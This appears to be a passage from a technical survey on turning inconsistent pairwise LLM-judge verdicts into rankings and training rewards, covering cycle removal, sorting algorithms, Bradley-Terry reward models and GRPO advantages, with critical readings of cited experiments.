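With 20 models there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, and no known method finds the best one quickly in all cases. Breaking cycles one at a time can fail because a pair may belong to many cycles, and the smallest removal that breaks one cycle may leave several others intact. *Upper bounds on minimum size of feedback arc set of directed multigraphs* (2024) cites a proof by Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair has a winner. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP, and most computer scientists think it does not.

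For most comparisons of language models, however, a program can find an exact solution. The best order of the lower-ranked items doesn't depend on the order of the items above them, so the program can store the best order of each subset and use it to find the best orders of larger subsets. Twenty models have about a million subsets, which a laptop can process in seconds. Each additional model doubles the number of subsets, so the method becomes impractical well before a hundred models.

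For larger pools, Eades, Lin and Smyth published a fast heuristic in 1993. It fills the ranking from both ends:

1. While some remaining item beats none of the others, put it in the lowest free place and remove it from the graph.
2. While some remaining item loses to none of the others, put it in the highest free place and remove it.
3. If items are left, choose the one with the most wins minus losses against the other remaining items. Put it in the highest free place, remove it and return to step 1.

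In the example, D beats no one and goes last. A, B and C then have one win and one loss each, so the choice in step 3 is arbitrary. If the program takes the first item in its list, list order determines which answer ranks first. Using margins instead of counts removes the tie. A beats B by 40 verdicts and loses to C by 20, for a balance of +20, while B has 0 and C has −20. The heuristic then picks A and returns the Kemeny ranking.

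If every pair carries the same weight, ordering the items by win total contradicts at most five times as many verdicts as the Kemeny ranking. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra established this guarantee in a paper that *Tournament Ranking* (2026) cites. Some sets of verdicts come arbitrarily close to the factor of five. The guarantee also covers Bradley-Terry in a balanced design, where it gives the same order as win totals.

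In the example, ranking by wins contradicts 225 verdicts, which is 1.2 times the Kemeny ranking's 185 and well within the guaranteed factor of five. But the guarantee is uninformative for verdicts this inconsistent, since five times 185 is more than all 600. Either a ranking or its reverse contradicts at most half of the verdicts, so the guarantee is only informative if the Kemeny ranking contradicts less than a tenth. *Tournament Ranking* also cites a polynomial-time scheme by Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy that gets as close to the optimum as desired, although its running time grows steeply with the required accuracy.

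Unlike counting, Rank Centrality, the random-walk method mentioned under Bradley-Terry, gives more weight to wins over strong opponents. At each step, the walk picks a random opponent of the current item and moves there with a probability equal to that opponent's win rate against the item. Otherwise it stays. The more time the walk spends on an item, the higher the item ranks. In the example, B gains little from its 90% win rate against D because the walk is seldom at D, while A gains a lot from its 70% win rate against B. As a result, A comes almost level with B. Huang and colleagues note that Rank Centrality is closely related to PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive.

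### Cycle removal against human rankings

Gupta and Kumar tested whether removing cycles brings a judge's ranking closer to a human one. They ranked eight summarisation systems on coherence with five methods: win rate, Bradley-Terry, Copeland scores, the Schulze method and an exact minimum feedback arc set. They compared each ranking with human ratings using Kendall's correlation. The table converts each correlation into the number of system pairs, out of 28, that the method orders the same way as the human ranking, assuming no tied ranks.

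| Judge | Win rate, Bradley-Terry and Copeland | Schulze and exact cycle removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23 | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 23 |

Exact cycle removal raises agreement with the human order by one pair for one judge, lowers it by one for another and leaves it unchanged for the other two. Gupta and Kumar conclude that it adds noise, but a difference of one pair in 28 is too small to show which method is better. The choice of judge matters far more. Mistral-Small agrees with the human order on 15 pairs, about what a random ranking would achieve, whichever method produces the ranking.

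The comparison also left few cycles to remove. Many individual documents had cycles, but the correlations use one ranking per judge, pooled over all 30 documents, and pooling averages out most cycles before any method is applied. The human ranking can't contain a cycle because it comes from average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Cycle removal could matter more when ranking the answers to a single prompt, as in training.

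### Discarding prompts with many cycles

Huang and colleagues remove far more verdicts. If a prompt produces many short cycles, they discard all of its verdicts, including those that aren't part of any cycle.

They used the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which fall into eight categories of ten. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each question, 20 models answered all five versions, and a judge compared all 190 pairs of answers to each version. This gave 50 comparison graphs per category, one for each version of each question. They counted the cycles of three and four models in each graph and kept the 25 graphs with the fewest. From these they repeatedly drew 20 at random, fitted Bradley-Terry scores with ties counted as half-wins, and measured the distance between the resulting ranking and one from Chatbot Arena, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed.

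The judges were GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, a small open model trained for judging. The table gives the mean distances. "Counting" stands for Copeland scores computed from random sets of 40 unfiltered graphs.

| Category | GPT-5: filtered | Unfiltered | Counting | Prometheus: filtered | Unfiltered | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
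| Extraction | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
| Humanities | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Math | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Reasoning | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Roleplay | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| STEM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Writing | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
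| Average | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.074 |

Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 with Prometheus. This is equivalent to Spearman's correlation with the Arena ranking rising from 0.86 to 0.89 and from 0.83 to 0.86. Counting did better than filtering in humanities and reasoning with both judges, and in STEM and writing with Prometheus. With Prometheus, counting achieved most of the average improvement without discarding any prompts because of cycles.

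The gain is concentrated in a few categories. With GPT-5, extraction and writing account for nearly all of it, and the small gains and losses in other categories almost cancel out. With Prometheus, extraction alone accounts for more than half. Chatbot Arena has no extraction category, so Huang and colleagues measured the extraction improvement, the largest of any category, by agreement with Chatbot Arena's instruction-following rankings.

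They kept 25 graphs because the distance to the Arena rankings is lowest at about that number. The reported gain is measured against the same rankings, so it is probably somewhat too large. But filtering reduced the average distance at every number of graphs they tried, from 10 to 50 per category. It also reduced the distance on two other benchmarks, from 0.092 to 0.082 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and from 0.021 to 0.013 on MATH.

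### Whether cyclic prompts contain only errors

Huang and colleagues justify filtering partly with a theorem. Suppose the models have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with the same probability, independently of all other pairs. Taking the majority verdict on each pair across many graphs then recovers the true order, and this takes half as many graphs if none of them contains a cycle. For 20 models and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the formulas give about 13 graphs instead of 27. But only about one graph in 10¹⁶ from that judge would contain no cycle, and even at 95% accuracy only one in 6,000 would. The experiment kept the graphs with the fewest cycles, which is a much weaker condition than having none. The theorem also assumes that every cycle results from an error, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

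Their data do show that graphs with more cycles give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. We would expect this if the judge made more errors on those prompts, but also if the models' answers were equally good. When answers are equally good, the judge picks winners more or less at random, and every model wins about half of its comparisons. Discarding such prompts removes noise and leaves the expected order of the models unchanged, but it exaggerates the differences between them. For example, if two models are equal on half of all prompts and one wins 80% of the time on the rest, it wins only 65% of the time overall.

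The filter is especially likely to remove prompts of this kind because of how it handles ties. It represents a tie as two arrows, one in each direction, and ignores only cycles made up entirely of ties, so two ties and a win among three models count as a cycle. The filter can therefore drop a prompt because the judge correctly declared many near-equal answers tied.

More serious problems arise if the models excel in different ways. Suppose each pass of the four-answer example is a separate prompt and the verdicts are independent draws at the given win rates. If we discard the passes with a cycle among A, B and C, then A beats B in 61% of the remaining passes, B beats C in 61%, and A beats C in 54%. Filtering has turned the judge's real 60% preference for C over A into a majority for A, and the remaining verdicts show no sign of a cycle.

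The filter can also miss a cycle completely. The six rankings given earlier produce the same tallies, but no single pass contains a cycle, so the filter would keep all six and the majorities would still form a cycle.

In one control experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the two graphs with the fewest cycles for each question, instead of the 25 best graphs in a category, so that every question counted equally. With GPT-5, the average distance was 0.070, slightly worse than without filtering, and the gains in extraction and writing disappeared. With Prometheus, the average distance was 0.076, and about half of the original gain remained. So filtering helped GPT-5 by dropping questions, not by selecting the clearest wording of each. With only ten questions per category, a few unusual ones could account for the result.

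In the humanities category with GPT-5, Huang and colleagues got a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's when they kept all the graphs, so the discarded ones must have contained useful information. The rule always discards half of the graphs, and there was the least reason to do so in humanities because it had the fewest short cycles.

GPT-5 compared each pair in only one presentation order, so position bias may have contributed to some of its cycles. Judging each pair in both orders would have reduced that bias without discarding any prompts. Prometheus did this, and graded the answers separately when its two verdicts disagreed.

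Huang and colleagues caution that fewer cycles don't always mean a more accurate ranking. Paraphrasing the questions usually produced more cycles and ties, which they attribute to close contests between similarly strong models. They add that if preferences really are cyclic, the filtered ranking is only the closest transitive approximation.

Ranking the models on the discarded prompts alone would test the assumption more directly. If those prompts contain only random error, rankings from two random halves of them should agree no better than chance. If the two rankings agree with each other but differ from the ranking on the retained prompts, the filter is discarding real differences between the models.

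## Sorting with an inconsistent judge

Judging every pair of n answers takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 answers. Sorting algorithms need far fewer, roughly in proportion to n log n, because they infer most of the verdicts. If the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the algorithm puts X above Z without comparing them. This inference is safe if the verdicts are transitive. If they form a cycle, the ranking depends on which comparison the algorithm skipped.

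The table gives approximate numbers for 100 answers. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles them.

| Method | Procedure | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | compare every pair and count wins | 4,950 |
| Merge sort | sort short lists, then merge them by comparing their top answers | 540 |
| Randomised quicksort | compare every answer with a random one (the pivot), then sort winners and losers separately | 650 |
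| Heapsort | arrange the answers in a tree, remove the top one, repair the tree and repeat | 1,000 |
| Ten bubble-sort passes | move up the list comparing neighbours, and swap them if the lower one wins | 990 |
| Knockout | pair the answers at random and let the winners advance | 99 |

### Why the output looks consistent

Insertion sort is too slow for long lists, but it shows the problem clearly. It adds one item at a time, comparing each new item with those already in the list, from the bottom up, until it loses. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

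| Input order | Comparisons made | Output | Comparison skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B, B beats C | A, B, C | C against A |
| B, C, A | B beats C, C beats A | B, C, A | A against B |
| C, A, B | C beats A, A beats B | C, A, B | B against C |

Each output agrees with both verdicts the program collected and contradicts the one it skipped. The other three input orders produce the same three rankings.

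The same thing happens with longer lists, and with merge sort and quicksort. A new verdict can close a cycle only if a chain of earlier verdicts already connects the two items. None of the three algorithms ever compares such a pair:

- **Insertion sort.** Nothing has beaten the new item yet, and it has beaten only items below its next opponent. No chain connects the two.
- **Merge sort.** The program compares the top items of two lists. Neither has beaten anything in the other list, because a winner leaves its list at once. The items below them haven't met the other list at all.
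- **Quicksort.** The items in a group haven't met each other, and they all had the same results against earlier pivots. A chain that leaves the group through an earlier pivot can't return to it.

The collected verdicts therefore never contain a cycle, even if the judge picks winners at random, so counting circular triads in the records of such a sort always gives zero.

These three algorithms output rankings in which each item has beaten the one directly below it. If every comparison in the four-answer example returns the majority verdict, the only possible rankings are ABCD, BCAD and CABD. Bradley-Terry's ranking, BACD, can't occur because A beats B.

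Heapsort differs because it sometimes compares items whose order earlier verdicts already imply. Suppose a new answer, E, beats A, B and C, and the tree starts with E at the top, B and A below it, and C below B. The program first checks the tree and records that B beats C, A beats B and E beats A. It then removes E, moves C to the top and compares C with A. C wins, which completes the cycle. The output is E, C, A, B, even though B beat C earlier. Standard heapsort doesn't check for such contradictions, so it raises no error.

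### How far one wrong verdict spreads

The judge from the earlier example ranks eight answers correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. With win counting, this mistake takes only one win away from the best answer. Merge sort compares these two answers only if it pairs them in the first round, which happens one time in seven when the input order is random. The best answer is then placed behind the worst. Every other answer beats the worst and goes ahead of both, so the best answer finishes last.

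Quicksort compares the best and worst answers only if one of them is the first pivot. If the pivot is the worst answer, the best finishes last, and if the pivot is the best answer, the worst finishes first. Either ranking contradicts six verdicts, while the correct ranking contradicts only one.

Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Algorithms*, cite a guarantee by Ailon, Charikar and Newman for quicksort with random pivots. The expected number of contradicted verdicts, including those the program never requested, is at most three times the minimum. The example with one wrong verdict comes close to this limit. With n answers, the program compares the best and worst with probability 2/n, and its ranking then contradicts n−2 verdicts. Otherwise it contradicts one. The expected number is

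(1 − 2/n) · 1 + (2/n)(n − 2) = 3 − 6/n,

which approaches three as n grows. The corresponding factor for ranking by win totals is five, but that guarantee holds for every run, and it requires all the comparisons. Quicksort's guarantee is only an average over random pivots, and it concerns agreement with the judge, which may itself be wrong.

Lall and colleagues tested quicksort on lists of 100 product reviews, restaurant reviews, sentences and cities, with Qwen3 models as judges. Quicksort gave the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it beat direct scoring with a 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four collections and matched it on the fourth. The review lists contained 20 reviews for each star rating, so cycles among equally rated reviews could do little harm.

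They also tested a bitonic sorting network, which compares a fixed sequence of positions regardless of earlier results. It makes 1,792 comparisons for 128 items, but many can run at the same time, so it needs only 28 rounds. Some of these comparisons repeat earlier ones or involve pairs whose order is already implied, so a bitonic network can run into a cycle, as heapsort can. It has no rule for resolving cycles, and whether it corrects a wrong verdict or passes it on depends on where the verdict occurs. Quicksort had the better trade-off in these tests.

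### Search results and the influence of the starting order

Sorting with language models became popular in search, where a fast keyword method such as BM25 finds 100 passages and a language model improves their order. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of doing this: comparing all pairs, heapsort, and ten bubble-sort passes, which the paper called a sliding window. The judge saw each pair in both orders, with the conservative rule for ties.

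The table gives their results with FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The measure, NDCG@10, rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Average of seven BEIR collections | TREC 2019, starting order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 50.6 | 48.0 | 45.2 | – |
| All pairs | 72.4 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 72.4 |
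| Heapsort | 71.9 | 69.4 | 49.8 | – |
| Ten passes | 72.7 | 70.5 | 53.6 | 64.8 |

Heapsort did worse than comparing all pairs on each of the seven BEIR collections, by three points on average. Counting wins across all pairs lets errors in different comparisons offset each other, whereas heapsort places a passage based on a few verdicts. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from cycles and how much from ties or random errors.

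Ten passes use a fifth as many comparisons as all pairs and seem to do at least as well, but their lead on BEIR comes entirely from one collection, Touché. BM25's original order scores 44.2 there, higher than either method, and ten passes keep more of that order. On the other six collections, all pairs scores about half a point higher on average.

The last column shows how much each method depends on input order. With a transitive judge that declares no ties, ten passes put the right ten passages on top from any starting order. With the real judge, reversing BM25's order lowered the ten-pass score by nearly eight points, while the score for all pairs hardly changed. Qin and colleagues still call the ten-pass method "quite robust". They also describe heapsort as largely insensitive to input order, but didn't include it in this test.

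A wrong verdict stops a passage from rising past its neighbour. Later passes may repeat the comparison, which helps only if the judge doesn't repeat the mistake.

### Merge sort with a beam search

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces PairS, a merge sort that uses the judge's probability for each answer to try to reduce the damage from uncertain verdicts. The greedy version always follows the more probable verdict. The beam version also pursues the less probable one when the judge is uncertain, and keeps the most promising partial rankings. The number of comparisons ranges from about n log n for the greedy version to about n² for a wide beam without pruning.

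PairS still assumes a form of transitivity, because it scores a ranking by multiplying only the win rates between neighbours. In the four-answer example, A, B, C, D scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392, and C, A, B, D scores 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378. The first score leaves out C's win over A, and the second leaves out B's win over C. If B beat D 95% of the time instead of 90%, the second score would rise to 0.399 and C would come first, even though D is last in both rankings. The Kemeny ranking, which counts every pair, would stay the same.

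The beam limits the effect of a wrong verdict only if the judge was unsure. A confident mistake spreads as it would in ordinary merge sort. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the coherence of summaries, the beam raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.42. With GPT-4-Turbo, the correlation was 0.53 with or without the beam. In a test on coherence, the greedy version needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo for similar accuracy. Elo used randomly chosen pairs, though, so this gap reflects both how the pairs were chosen and how each method combines the verdicts.

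Liu and colleagues also ran each version ten times with different random seeds and treated the spread of the correlations as a measure of transitivity. If a judge always repeats its verdicts, declares no ties and is transitive, every input order produces the same ranking. A spread is therefore a sign of some inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether cycles, position bias or random error caused it.

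### Knockout and Swiss-style tournaments

In a knockout among A, B, C and D, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins. If A meets D, B beats C in the other match and then loses to A. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C meets D, A beats B and then loses to C. The random first-round draw therefore decides the winner, even though every verdict agrees with the majority.

In a knockout, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer, but among 1,000 answers it plays at most ten matches. If each match had a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, the best answer would win the knockout about 90% of the time. Comparing a current champion with each remaining answer in turn also takes 999 comparisons, but the best answer would have to win about 500 of them on average. When Lall and colleagues had language models find the largest of 1,000 integers, only the knockout worked reliably.

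Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) grade answers with a knockout tournament in *Knockout LLM Assessment*. In each match the judge scores both answers and the higher score advances. An answer's final grade is the average of its scores, so an answer eliminated by a judging mistake keeps the scores it has but gets no more. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, the average correlation with human grades was 0.475, compared with 0.405 when it graded each answer alone. The correlation improved in eight of nine tests, but for Llama 3.1 70B on translations it fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can grade a translation well without comparing it to others, and that seeing other translations only adds noise.

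Xu and colleagues designed a Swiss-style tournament, SWIM, to reduce the cost of their round robin. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on all instructions.
2. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all results so far.
3. Compare the new model with the model closest to it in score that it hasn't met, and refit.
4. Repeat step 3 until the new model has met about log₂ s opponents, where s is the number of models already ranked.

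For 20 models, this takes 65 pairings instead of 190. A wrong result doesn't fix a model's place permanently, because the fit weighs that result against all the other results. Each result also averages verdicts on 805 instructions, so one wrong verdict barely changes it.

SWIM's agreement with Chatbot Arena was nearly identical to that of the full round robin. But the averaged majorities contained no cycles, so this result doesn't show how SWIM would handle them. If A, B and C are the only models, SWIM makes two comparisons and, like a sort, never finds the cycle. With more models, it can compare all three pairs in a cycle, but the Bradley-Terry scores won't reveal the cycle. SWIM also favours comparisons between closely rated models, which can change the ranking, as with GDPval-AA.

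### Batching, caching and the cheapest sort

A graphics processor can run several comparisons at once, so the method with the fewest comparisons isn't always the fastest. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts calls to the model, treating a batch of comparisons as one call. Its experiments used five open models to find the ten best of 100 search results.

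With one comparison per call, heapsort needed the fewest calls. With two per call, quicksort needed 44% fewer calls than heapsort, because comparisons with the same pivot don't depend on each other and can be batched. Heapsort can't batch its comparisons because each depends on the last. With batches of 128, quicksort ran 5.5 times faster at similar ranking quality. Storing and reusing earlier verdicts cut bubble sort's calls by 46% on average.

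Wisznia and colleagues state that caching doesn't affect the ranking. This is true if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Bubble sort already repeats some comparisons, which tests whether the judge is consistent, but caching removes these repeats.

Ranking quality was fairly stable across the algorithms, although bubble sort did notably well on some collections, including Touché. Wisznia and colleagues suggest that comparing neighbours may work better when transitivity fails. But bubble sort also tends to keep BM25's order, which is at least as plausible an explanation for the Touché result.

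### Tied tiers and the effect of cycles on accuracy

*BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) turns cycles into ties. Its judge ranks several passages in one call, so a ranking of five passages supplies ten pairwise preferences. The program adds these to a comparison graph and infers the remaining preferences from chains of preferences. If chains run both ways between two passages, it puts them in the same tier. It stops when it has established how each of the current top passages relates to every other passage.

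On 14 search collections with five judge models, BlitzRank matched or exceeded the accuracy of comparable methods while using 25–40% fewer tokens. It nearly matched the quality of pairwise reranking with a seventh of the tokens. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that cycles indicate passages that are hard to separate, not noise. These two explanations overlap, because a judge is most likely to order passages at random when they are hard to separate.

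Tiers show only the cycles the program happens to find. The first two groups in each BlitzRank query have no chain between them, and BlitzRank uses this fact to prove that every query adds information. If the judge compared only two passages per call, no verdict could close a cycle, for the same reason as in merge sort. Larger queries can reveal cycles, but a single wrong verdict that places the bottom of a chain above its top puts the whole chain in one tier.

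Agrawal and colleagues also cite a proof by Dey (2017) that finding the items with the highest Copeland score, meaning those that beat the most opponents, can take on the order of n² comparisons. So no sorting method that uses only about n log n comparisons can always find them.

How much real cycles reduce ranking accuracy is still unclear. Wisznia and colleagues leave the question to future work, and Pokharel and colleagues point out that earlier studies report consistency and ranking accuracy in separate tables. BlitzRank ranked search results well despite some cycles, but a proper test would vary the share of cyclic triads while keeping the judge's accuracy on individual pairs fixed.

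### Checking the skipped comparisons

A developer can find many of the hidden cycles by setting aside a small part of the budget. For 100 answers, 54 extra comparisons would add about 10% to the cost of a merge sort. There are three useful ways to spend them:

- **Repeat a comparison in the same order.** A different verdict reveals random error.
- **Swap the two answers.** If verdicts change more often than in plain repeats, the judge has position bias.
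- **Compare a pair that the sort skipped.** If the lower answer wins, the verdicts contain a cycle.

If merge sort returns X, Y and Z in consecutive places, the judge has already preferred X to Y and Y to Z, so checking the three for a cycle takes only one more comparison, between X and Z. In the four-answer example, comparing the first and third answers exposes the cycle in any of the three rankings the sort could return. Before attributing a cycle to the judge's criteria, the developer should repeat all three comparisons in both orders, since one random error could also produce a cycle.

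Cycles are most likely among close neighbours, so testing only those pairs overestimates how often the ranking contradicts the judge across the whole list. A random sample of skipped pairs avoids this bias. If the higher-ranked answer wins all 50 comparisons in such a sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the ranking contradicts fewer than about 6% of the skipped verdicts.

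## Rewards computed from pairwise verdicts

Developers turn pairwise verdicts into training rewards in two ways. Some collect verdicts first and use them to train a reward model, which can then score an answer without comparing it to another. Others have the judge compare several answers to the same prompt during training and compute rewards directly from those verdicts. Reward models behave much like Bradley-Terry fits, while the second method mostly counts each answer's wins. Contradictory verdicts can do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because training shifts the model's answers toward those that earn more reward.

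### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which builds it from a pre-trained language model and trains it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. If the judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

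loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the negative log-likelihood of one verdict. Training is therefore a Bradley-Terry fit in which a neural network supplies the scores.

Suppose the data contain A over B, B over C and C over A, once each. The three score differences add up to zero, and because −log σ is convex, the total loss is lowest when they are equal, and therefore all zero. A, B and C then get the same reward. The loss is log 2, or 0.69, per verdict, the same as for a judge that tossed a coin. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so the cycle pulls the three rewards together, but verdicts on other prompts can still push them apart.

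The rewards are no longer equal when one pair appears more often than the others. If the data contain A over B twice, and B over C and C over A once each, the best-fitting scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. The resulting order, A, C, B, contradicts both B over C and C over A, whereas A, B, C would contradict only C over A. The extra copy of A over B puts A first and B last, even though A lost to C and B beat C.

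Missing pairs have a larger effect. The table uses the win rates from the four-answer example, assumes the data include only two of the three pairs in the cycle, and sets the lowest reward to 0.

| Pairs in the data | A | B | C | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0 | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | 1.25 | 0.41 | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | 0.85 | 0 | 1.25 | C, A, B |

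Each set of rewards fits its data perfectly, so the problem can't be detected from the training loss. In the procedure the textbook describes, each comparison uses two answers drawn at random from a pool, so chance can determine which of these orders the reward model learns.

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that learning a total order is the wrong approach when preferences are cyclic, because every answer loses to some other answer and no best policy exists. A policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Asking the judge about each criterion separately reduced intransitivity in their tests but didn't eliminate it. Even when preferences are cyclic, a reward model always gives training a definite target, which is B for the 600 verdicts in the example.

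### From group comparisons to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method that compares answers within a group. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and each receives a reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the group advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and s its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards can come from a reward model, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), or directly from comparisons within the group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use each answer's win rate against the rest of its group, although their answers are generated images.

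The way a program handles the cycle in the four-answer example changes the advantages considerably.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win rates from all 600 verdicts | +0.50 | +0.81 | +0.40 | −1.71 |
| wins on the majority graph: 2, 2, 2, 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| wins minus losses after dropping C over A: 2, 1, 0, −3 | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| wins minus losses after reversing C over A: 3, 1, −1, −3 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

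Counting wins makes C more likely, dropping C's win over A gives C an advantage of zero, and reversing that win makes C less likely. The third row changes because an arrow is missing, not because losses are subtracted. When every pair is decided and every arrow is kept, wins minus losses give the same advantages as wins alone.

The majority graph doesn't determine which arrow to drop. Dropping A over B instead gives +1.07 to B, +0.53 to C and 0 to A, while dropping B over C gives +1.07 to C, +0.53 to A and 0 to B. The margins would identify C over A as the weakest majority, but in training the judge usually compares each pair only once or twice. That is too few comparisons for useful margins, so the differences in reward among A, B and C come from a tie-break.

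The harm depends on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, each of the three answers gets +0.53 on average, and the tie-break only adds noise. Picking the first answer in the list has the same effect if the list is in random order. But if the program sorts the answers by length, or always lists one kind of answer first, the tie-break adds a small reward for that property in every group with such a cycle.

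### Topological Consensus Rewards

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), a method that removes cycles before computing rewards. It also defines the cycle incidence rate as the share of groups whose comparison graph contains at least one cycle. Ties add no arrow to the graph.

They measured the rate on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one good answer and three worse ones. Between 5 and 9% of groups contained a cycle (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2), compared with the 62.5% expected from random choices without ties. If no pair ties, one or two of the four triples in a cyclic group are circular, so roughly 1 to 4% of all triples are circular, which is close to what Gupta and Kumar found for summaries. Groups that a single policy writes during training may well have higher rates, since their answers are closer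 in quality.

TCR rests on a noise model in which the answers have a true order and each verdict is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Suppose a wrong arrow runs from a worse answer to a better one. Any answer ranked between the two completes a circular triad if its own two verdicts are right, which has probability p². For a correct arrow, both of those verdicts would have to be wrong, which has probability (1−p)². Answers ranked above or below both contribute p(1−p) in either case. If the two answers are d places apart among n, a wrong arrow therefore belongs to

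(d−1)p² + (n−d−1)p(1−p)

circular triads on average. For a correct arrow, (1−p)² replaces p². The table gives the results for four answers and p = 0.8.

| Answers compared | Triads with a wrong arrow | Triads with a correct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| neighbours in the true order | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| two places apart | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| best and worst | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Wrong verdicts belong to more cycles on average than correct ones, but only when the two answers are at least two places apart in the ranking. Liu and colleagues claim that this difference holds at any distance, yet the averages are identical for neighbouring answers. Cycles therefore don't help find mistakes between neighbours, which are most of the mistakes AI judges make.

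The method has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair in the group, and each win adds an arrow to the graph.
2. The Eades heuristic, described earlier, puts the answers in order.
3. The program deletes every arrow that points against this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and the usual group normalisation follows.

In simulated groups of 8 to 12 answers, with p from 0.7 to 0.9, 85% of the deleted arrows were wrong, compared with 20% of all arrows. Accuracy was lower in smaller groups, at 76% for eight answers, and the simulations didn't include groups of four.

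Under the noise model, all three arrows in a cycle like the one in the example are equally likely to be wrong. Three of the six possible orders of A, B and C make one arrow wrong, and the other three make two wrong. Weighting these orders by their likelihood gives a probability of (2−p)/3 that the deleted arrow is wrong. At p = 0.8 that is 40%, so the program deletes a correct verdict more often than a wrong one. The other kind of cyclic group of four has two circular triads that share an arrow. Deleting the shared arrow breaks both, but the heuristic starts with a tie between two answers, and if it picks the wrong one it deletes two arrows instead of one.

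### What the Arena-Hard results support

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user requests from WildChat, a collection of chat logs, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran each method five times with different random seeds and chose checkpoints on another 200 requests. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation over five runs |
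|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| score for each answer by itself | 48.4 | 0.9 |
| win rate | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Elo | 52.0 | 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 | 1.1 |
| random arrow removed from each cycle | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| random arrow reversed in each cycle | 51.0 | 1.0 |

With five runs, each mean has a standard error of about half a point. TCR leads win rate by 1.3 points, which is about two standard errors of the difference (t-test, p ≈ 0.09). Its leads over Elo and HodgeRank have p-values of about 0.2 and 0.6. Liu and colleagues mention t-tests with a correction for multiple comparisons but report no p-values. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would require about 11 runs per method, and a difference of 0.4 points more than 100.

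A second experiment compared TCR, Elo and win rate under four judge prompts, and TCR scored highest with all four. Its average lead over win rate was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.3. TCR therefore probably does slightly better than win rate in this set-up, although the first experiment alone wasn't enough to show it. One of the four prompts was also used in the first experiment, and all three methods scored about a point lower with it this time, a shift as large as the differences between the methods.

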